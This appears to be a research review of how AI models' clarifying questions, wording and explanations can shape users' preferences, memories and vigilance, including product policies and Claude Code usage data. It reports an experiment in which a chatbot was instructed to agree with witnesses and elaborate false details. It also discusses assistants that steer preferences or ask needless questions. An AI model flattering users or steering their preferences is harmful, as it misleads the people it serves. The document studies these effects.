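Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether wording changes how people express a goal they already have. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI system on people's choices between pairs of outcomes. Inferring what people value from those choices requires assuming a rule for how they choose.

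Participants first learned a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. They could prefer the path that had earned more points so far, or the one closer to the best possible play, which might mean heading for the destination instead of detouring for a coin.

Nine people saw a neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?" Two other groups of nine saw wordings meant to favour one rule or the other. The table shows how often people's choices matched the rule.

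| Question | Rule it should favour | Match with neutral question | Match with this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | More points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Closer to best play | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The question about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant effect of 10.4 percentage points, about half the effect of training people to follow the same rule. The question about decision-making had no clear effect, perhaps because people already tended to choose that way. With only nine people per group, both results are uncertain. The significance test for the match rates also treated each choice as a separate observation, although each person made about 50 choices.

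In a follow-up, ten people per group played a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. One group saw the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to draw attention both to the points earned and to where the vehicle ended up. The question did not shift choices towards the intended rule by a statistically significant amount, but it did shift them significantly towards the rule about good play. Even people who try to steer answers may therefore be unable to predict the result.

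Because the researchers had taught everyone the same goal, the wording probably changed how people applied it rather than the goal itself. This shift can help a training method infer the goal more accurately if it makes people's choices fit the rule the method assumes. In the main experiment, the method learned good play more often from answers to the reworded questions. The same shift would mislead an assistant that assumed the wrong rule. For example, a user who is asked which hotel "looks better value" may pick the cheapest, and the assistant may then conclude that price is the user's top priority.

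### Questions that assume something false

An assistant's question can contain a false assumption, like the invented "You mentioned" statements in the training experiment by Bose and colleagues. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how such assumptions affect witnesses. They showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and asked most of them 25 yes/no questions, five of which were misleading. One mentioned the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

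Some people filled in a survey form, some answered a chatbot that only read out the questions, and others answered a chatbot that also responded to their answers. A control group went straight to the memory test. The researchers had told the responsive chatbot to agree with whatever people said. When someone accepted the false detail about the car, it praised their attention and added details of its own.

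| | False memories right after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details that people remembered as true. The survey form and the chatbot that only asked questions did not differ significantly, so a chatbot's agreement and elaboration probably did more harm than the chat format. After a week, the gap between the most misleading chatbot and the control group had narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16, because the control group's memories had also got worse.

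These questions were deliberately misleading, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to the effect an ordinary assistant would have. The experiments also tested people's memories of an event rather than their wishes. But they show why an assistant should not assume something the user hasn't said and then treat agreement as confirmation.

### Preferences that form during the conversation

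Defining steering as moving people away from what they want assumes that they already want something. Baruch Fischhoff (1991) and James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne (1998) argued that people often form preferences while answering, using whatever the situation brings to mind. On that view, people can give different answers to different questions without any of the answers being a mistake.

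Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish these constructed preferences from answers that reflect no preference, which people may give to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. They describe the signs of a genuine preference: it stays similar over time and under equivalent wordings, fits the person's related attitudes and predicts what the person does. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from RLHF data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

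Some preferences do seem stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people a description of ideal AI behaviour that each of them had written about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Seeing their own words may have encouraged them to agree, so the figure would probably have been lower if they had written a new description first.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that assistants should help people form preferences as well as ask about them. Someone buying their first hiking boots may not know that the depth of the lugs, the ridges on the sole, affects which ground the boots can handle. Asking them about lug depth is useless until they know this. The researchers distinguish features that people can judge when asked, such as price, from features they can judge only after seeing examples or hearing an explanation.

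In one experiment, 25 people were asked about ten features of a sweater. For each feature, they could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% used both kinds of help. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

In these figures, any written preference counts as a success. The study did not check whether people would have given the same answer a week later or after different examples, or whether they would have liked the sweater. Some might also have formed a preference without help if given more time to think.

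*DiscoverLLM* (2026) models stages between not knowing a preference and knowing it. Its simulated user can state a preference outright only after discovering it. Before that, the user might hint that a picture needs "a smaller, more domestic animal", or say only that the subject feels wrong. An assistant has to offer such a user something to react to, because repeating the question would not produce a clearer answer.

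### How well assistants help people work out what they want

COSHOP, a benchmark by Saracay and colleagues, tests whether an assistant can help a shopper develop preferences. It covers clothes, films and books, with 100 simulated shoppers in each category. Each shopper represents a real person, and the target is an item that person bought or rated highly.

A shopper starts with preferences about only a few features, on average about four out of 37 for clothes. The assistant has up to five turns to ask questions, show examples and explain features. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one using only the preferences formed so far, and the assistant succeeds if that is the target item.

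The study tested five models, all since superseded. The highest success rate in any category was 56%, by GPT-5.2 for clothes. GPT-4.1-mini had the best results for films (46%) and books (20%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it knew every preference from the start, but only 27.6% of the time after a conversation with a shopper, so searching was not the main problem.

GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time on average when shoppers could answer a question about any feature, but 27.7% of the time when some features needed examples or explanations, so asking more questions would not have been enough. The models typically did not explain technical features, and their examples often repeated what the shopper already knew. One in five of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already made clear.

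GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced its descriptions of its examples with complete ones. Real shoppers might find such long descriptions tiring, though, which the simulated shoppers did not.

COSHOP can't show whether an assistant steers people, because the right preference for each feature is whatever the target item has. As soon as the assistant mentions a feature such as lug depth in a suitable way, the shopper forms the correct preference about it. No explanation can mislead the shopper or make a minor feature seem decisive. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge two related simplifications, which are that a preference forms after one suitable action by the assistant and that it never changes afterwards.

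### When help becomes influence

An assistant that explains lug depth also makes the user care about it, and the user may then pay for boots made for terrain they will never walk on. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that any system that structures an interaction shapes what people attend to and how they evaluate it. The paper cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing what appeared in people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed, although nobody tried to persuade them of anything. Feeds are very different from explanations that a user has asked for, but the experiment shows that merely selecting what people see can affect them.

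One reply is that withholding an explanation influences people too. A first-time buyer without one may choose by price, by the photographs or by whatever the seller emphasises. This is a good argument against expecting assistants to be neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular explanation.

Another reply is that some influence gives people reasons they can examine. The survey question that mentioned casualties in Iraq changed many answers, but the casualties were relevant to the decision. A buyer can likewise consider the ground they plan to walk on and decide whether deep lugs are worth the money. But an assistant could mention only true and relevant facts and still favour expensive boots by leaving out other facts.

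The formal definition of influence doesn't separate teaching from manipulation either. Good and misleading explanations can both lead the user to want something they would not have wanted otherwise. The important question is whether the new preference is stable. Researchers could test this by giving people equally accurate explanations with different starting points, checking whether they reach similar preferences, and asking them again after they have used what they chose. If the preferences depend mainly on which explanation people heard, the assistant has shaped what they want as well as helping them discover it.

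### Less checking after a question

Even questions that correctly identify a preference can affect people's judgement. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, each participant considered three decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half of the participants answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. Every recommendation covered three topics, each with a fixed requirement and a matter of taste. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week, but people could choose whether to install it themselves.

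Each person saw three recommendations, two of which each broke one requirement. For example, the assistant might respect someone's wish to install the lock themselves but recommend one that would take two weeks to arrive. In the group that answered questions, one error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and the other concerned a topic it had not.

People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not. They also felt less need to double-check, although their general trust in the assistant was about the same.

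| | No questions | Two questions | Error on a topic asked about | Error on another topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% | 60% | 43% |
| Named the error in a written request | 38% | 30% | 23% | 37% |

The last two columns split the results of the group that answered questions by whether the assistant had asked about the topic. Almost all of the increase in accepted errors came from topics it had asked about. On the other topic, people accepted and reported errors at nearly the same rates as those who had answered no questions. The overall difference in reporting (30% against 38%) was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of topic was.

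Questions also raised the acceptance of correct recommendations, from 61% to 76%. The gap between acceptance of correct and flawed recommendations was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so both groups distinguished the two about equally well. Answering questions seems to have made people readier to accept any recommendation. Whether that is harmful depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If one recommendation in ten were flawed, people who answered questions would accept 13.5 more correct recommendations and 1.3 more flawed ones per 100. Asking questions would still do harm overall if the harm from accepting a flawed recommendation were more than about ten times the benefit of accepting a correct one.

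Part of the effect may have occurred because the flawed paragraphs offered people more of what they liked, rather than because the questions made them less careful. After people answered a question, the recommendation followed their stated preference on that topic. On every other topic, and on all topics for the group without questions, the assistant picked one of the two preferences at random. The same explanation could apply to the comparison between topics people were asked about and topics they weren't.

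Zheng and colleagues suggest that both explanations are partly true. A better fit can explain why people accepted more errors on the topics they had discussed, but it is a weaker explanation for why they felt they had fewer requirements to track. They may also have read faster because the topics were familiar. To separate the effects, researchers could give some people well-fitting recommendations without asking anything, and ask others questions but ignore their answers.

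The decisions were also imaginary, and people might check more carefully for errors before spending their own money. Missing an error would be serious in the hotel example, though, where a user who has just told the assistant they need step-free access may be less likely to notice that the hotel has stairs at the entrance.

### Safeguards

Survey research gives some support for asking an open question first. Pew Research Center generally puts open questions near the start of a survey, because people who have just answered closed questions on a topic are much more likely to repeat ideas from those questions. An assistant could begin by asking what matters most about the hotel and then ask about specific needs. It would still have to ask the specific questions, since people often leave out details they could easily provide.

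A "none of these" option lets users reject the assistant's list, but it may not be enough. In the election poll, only 8% of people named an issue that wasn't on the list. They had to volunteer it, though, and a visible option might work better. An "I don't know" option can also help. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding one dramatically changed the distribution of answers. For an assistant, it would separate users with no preference from those who pick an option to be helpful.

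Varying the order of options lets developers measure the bias, though it doesn't remove it for any one user. With 10,000 users split evenly between two orders, the comparison would have a standard error of at most about 1 percentage point, small enough to detect an effect of 3 points. With 500 users, the standard error would be about 4.5 points, too large to detect the same effect reliably. Varying the order of questions is harder for an adaptive assistant, because it may have to ask a less useful question first.

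An assistant can summarise what it has understood so that the user can correct it, but the evidence that this works is weak. In *PRISM-X*, people could edit their old descriptions and changed 57 characters on average. This shows that some people will make corrections, but not how many errors they would miss. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests people may approve a summary too easily, especially on topics they have just discussed. A summary should also stay close to the user's own words, given what happened when the witness chatbot elaborated on people's answers.

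Zheng and colleagues propose that the assistant check its recommendations more carefully on the topics it has asked about, where users are least likely to notice errors. This would take no effort from the user. They also suggest showing which requirements the assistant has checked, or asking the user to compare the result with the original requirements. They tested none of these ideas, but they cite earlier experiments in which prompting people to think harder reduced their overreliance on AI advice. People liked those prompts less, however.

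Developers can also check whether a question works differently for different groups of users. There is good evidence that such checks are necessary. The effect of the word "freedom" varied between countries, and people with less education are more likely to agree with a statement whatever it says. Asking each user the same thing twice would miss some of these differences. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another, and each may use the word consistently. To find such differences, developers need the methods testers use for differential item functioning, or interviews about what people took the question to mean. They can then reword the question or interpret each group's answers separately, and test whether the change worked.

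## What deployed assistants do

Commercial assistants already put clarifying questions to people who bring their own tasks and can leave whenever they like.

### How three products ask

ChatGPT's deep research mode may first ask questions to confirm what the user wants, according to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a similar mode for shoppers. Anthropic gives developers a tool called AskUserQuestion, which lets its Claude models ask an application's users multiple-choice questions.

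| | Deep research | Shopping research | Claude's question tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before the research begins | At the start | When a task has several valid approaches, often before Claude proposes a plan |
| How many | Not stated | Not stated | One to four at a time |
| Form | Questions, then a plan the user can edit | Questions about budget, recipient and features, then products to react to | Two to four options per question, with room for a typed answer |
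| Can users skip them? | Not stated | Not stated | The application can let them dismiss the questions and type a general reply |

The editable plan gives deep research users a second chance to correct a misunderstanding, and they can also interrupt the research later. Such corrections could prevent some of the well-sourced reports on the wrong question that Wen and colleagues found. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, can also show a plan at the start of ordinary answers so that users can redirect it while it works. But a plan contains only what the assistant has thought of, so users still have to notice what is missing.

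IBTimes UK's *OpenAI ChatGPT Shopping Research Tool Asks You Questions First* compares the tool's opening questions to a quiz. Shoppers then mark suggested products "More like this" or "Not interested", which should help people who find it easier to recognise what they like than to describe it. Other shopping assistants at the time often asked no questions. In an informal Bloomberg test reported by Fortune (2025), several of them had to suggest a gift for a mother, and only Amazon's Rufus first asked about her interests and the price range.

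By October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* described a different procedure, in which ChatGPT shows products first and shoppers ask for changes if the results don't suit them. The page doesn't mention shopping research, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has withdrawn that mode. Showing results first makes sense when people can quickly see what is wrong with them, but it works less well when the mistake is an omission, because users can't reject a guess about products they never see. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT leaves clown costumes out of a search for dog costumes because the user has said they dislike clowns, although they might have been happy with one on a dog.

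Claude shows its questions together on one card, so it can adapt only from one card to the next. If it put the earlier questions about a lift and a walk-in shower on one card, it would always ask both, instead of 1.68 on average, but it would interrupt the user only once.

Anthropic advises developers to add an "Other" choice with a text box to Claude's questions, because Claude's options won't always cover what people want. Claude stops work until the application returns an answer, so a user who ignores a question holds up the task. Subagents, to which Claude delegates parts of a task, cannot use the question tool. *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, from the agent software company LangChain, describes a similar tool in which every question is compulsory unless the agent marks it as optional. The agent therefore has to judge which answers it can do without.

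### What the makers tell their models

OpenAI's first published guidelines for its models, from 2024, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", as OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* shows. A later version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), explains when that is. The model should weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, and look for the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web before it asks. Unless a mistake would be too costly or the task is too unclear, it should usually make an attempt and tell the user what would improve the result. The document gives examples:

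| Request | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Assume Rochester, New York, and say so |
| The roster of "the Giants" | Ask which of three teams, unless it remembers which one the user supports |
| A Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories |
| Translate code and output only code | Assume where the code will run and note this in a comment |
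| Identify a pill from a blurry photo | Ask for the name on the label |

These examples mostly fit the theory. If nine in ten people who ask about Rochester mean the city in New York, a question would interrupt nine people to help one, who could easily correct the answer. With three equally likely teams, a guess would be wrong two times out of three. A wrong guess about a pill could be dangerous. In the translation example, a question could break a program that expects only code.

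OpenAI also tells models to assume that users have goals similar to an average, reasonable person's, so that the models don't ask trivial questions. This rule is good for typical users, but a model that relies on it alone will fail travellers who need step-free access, because the average traveller doesn't need it.

OpenAI requires agents that can spend money, send messages or delete files to have an agreed scope, which covers what the agent may do and when it must pause for approval. In one example, a user asks the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London, giving the dates, the departure airport and the area for the hotel. Before booking, the assistant lists what it intends to do, including its assumptions that the user wants non-stop flights and has a total budget of $4,000. The user can then confirm the plan once instead of answering several questions. But seeing $4,000 might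 lead them to accept a higher budget than they would have named. OpenAI also warns that asking for too many confirmations could teach people to approve everything automatically.

The Model Spec gives its general advice on asking questions the lowest level of authority, so developers and users can override it, for example by telling the model not to ask any. OpenAI's summary of its August 2026 update lists no change to this advice. The Model Spec also forbids models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI, which would remove one motive for steering users if the models follow the rule.

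Anthropic's guidelines are less specific about questions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) tells Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of a request, avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when there is genuine ambiguity. It says Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. It also distinguishes a user's immediate wishes and deeper goals from background standards, such as keeping a program in the same coding language. Users might not mention these standards even if asked about their goals, so an assistant that asks "What are you trying to achieve?" may still have to infer them or ask about them specifically.

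None of these documents mentions choosing questions by information gain or value of information. OpenAI's instruction to weigh a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking follows the same logic as value of information, but it gives no probabilities, formula or scale for comparing the two. Instead, the model uses judgment acquired in training to decide whether to ask and to write the questions. OpenAI trained its shopping model by reinforcement learning on shopping tasks, and Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but neither company's documents explain how the training rewards useful questions or penalises needless ones. A company could be calculating the value of its questions without having published the method.

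### How often assistants ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on real use. They cover Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, in late 2025 and early 2026. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the conversations, so they had Claude classify them.

In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller, and Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted. In the simulated tests described earlier, more reasoning effort led to fewer questions. The two results are compatible because the tests varied how long the model reasoned about the same requests, while the sessions involved different tasks.

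Anthropic suggests that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude might also ask more often on complex tasks simply because they involve more decisions, even if it asks about the same share of decisions on every task. Product features such as Claude Code's planning mode, where questions are especially common, may also matter.

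To find out why work stopped, the researchers examined 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. A turn is the stretch of work from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
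| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the first and third reasons for stopping, which account for 48% of stops, are mainly about what the user wants. The others concern facts, access or permission. Counting every stop therefore overstates how often an agent is trying to learn the user's unstated goal.

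The interruptions give a rough idea of how often a question might have helped. New users, with about ten sessions, interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. If the reasons were the same in both groups, users interrupted to add missing context or corrections in roughly 2 to 3% of turns. Some of those interruptions corrected plain mistakes that no question would have prevented. But many users probably waited until Claude had finished before correcting it, and these figures exclude those corrections.

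Experienced users let Claude work without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. People who disliked the product may have left before they became experienced, so the difference doesn't show how any one person's behaviour changes.

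The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most questions probably reached users who were still paying attention. By January 2026, however, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, long enough that a question could interrupt something else the user was doing.

Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This suggests that agents seldom need to ask just because an action can't be undone. Users still have to notice a mistake before they can undo it. This is easier in software, which accounted for nearly half of the actions, because developers can run the code and see whether it works.

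Claude Code's record doesn't show how it compares with a person doing the same job. Zheng and colleagues cite research by Shaikh et al., who found that language models produce far fewer "grounding acts" than people, meaning the questions and acknowledgements people use to check that they understand each other. The models tend to proceed as if that understanding already existed. The human rate isn't necessarily the right target for an assistant, because an assistant can often produce a first draft in seconds and let the user correct it, whereas a person who misunderstands a request may waste a day's work.

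### What logs cannot show

A failure can look like a success in a log. Suppose the assistant in the hotel example books a standard room for 1,000 users without asking anything, and 200 of them need step-free access. If half of those 200 notice the problem and ask for a change, the log contains 100 corrections and 900 bookings without a complaint, even though one in nine of those 900 users has a hotel they can't use.

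People often miss errors even when they are looking at them. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people three recommendations: one that was correct, one that broke a stated requirement, and one that contradicted its source. Six identified the broken requirement and only one identified the factual error. In the main experiment, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI, yet many accepted flawed recommendations.

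A lack of objections from users is especially hard to interpret after an assistant has asked a clarifying question. People who have answered questions accept more good recommendations but also more flawed ones, so a company that measured success by acceptance would count some of the errors users missed as a benefit of asking.

When a user doesn't answer a question, the reason is unclear. They may have found the question annoying, not known the answer or been called away. Search engines show results alongside the question, so the user may already have found what they needed. When a user does click on an answer, the click doesn't show whether the answer improved the results.

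Logs also contain no answers to questions that the assistant didn't ask. If it asks mainly when it is unsure, the recorded answers reveal little about the cases where it was confident and wrong. Developers could find some of these cases by having the assistant ask a question in a small, random share of the conversations in which it would normally have acted. In the hotel example, they could ask 1,000 such users about access and estimate the share who need it to within about 2.5 percentage points. This would burden some users with unnecessary questions and reveal only needs that someone had thought to ask about. Cancellations and returns could reveal other mistakes, but an assistant that only recommends a hotel or a product may never receive records of them.
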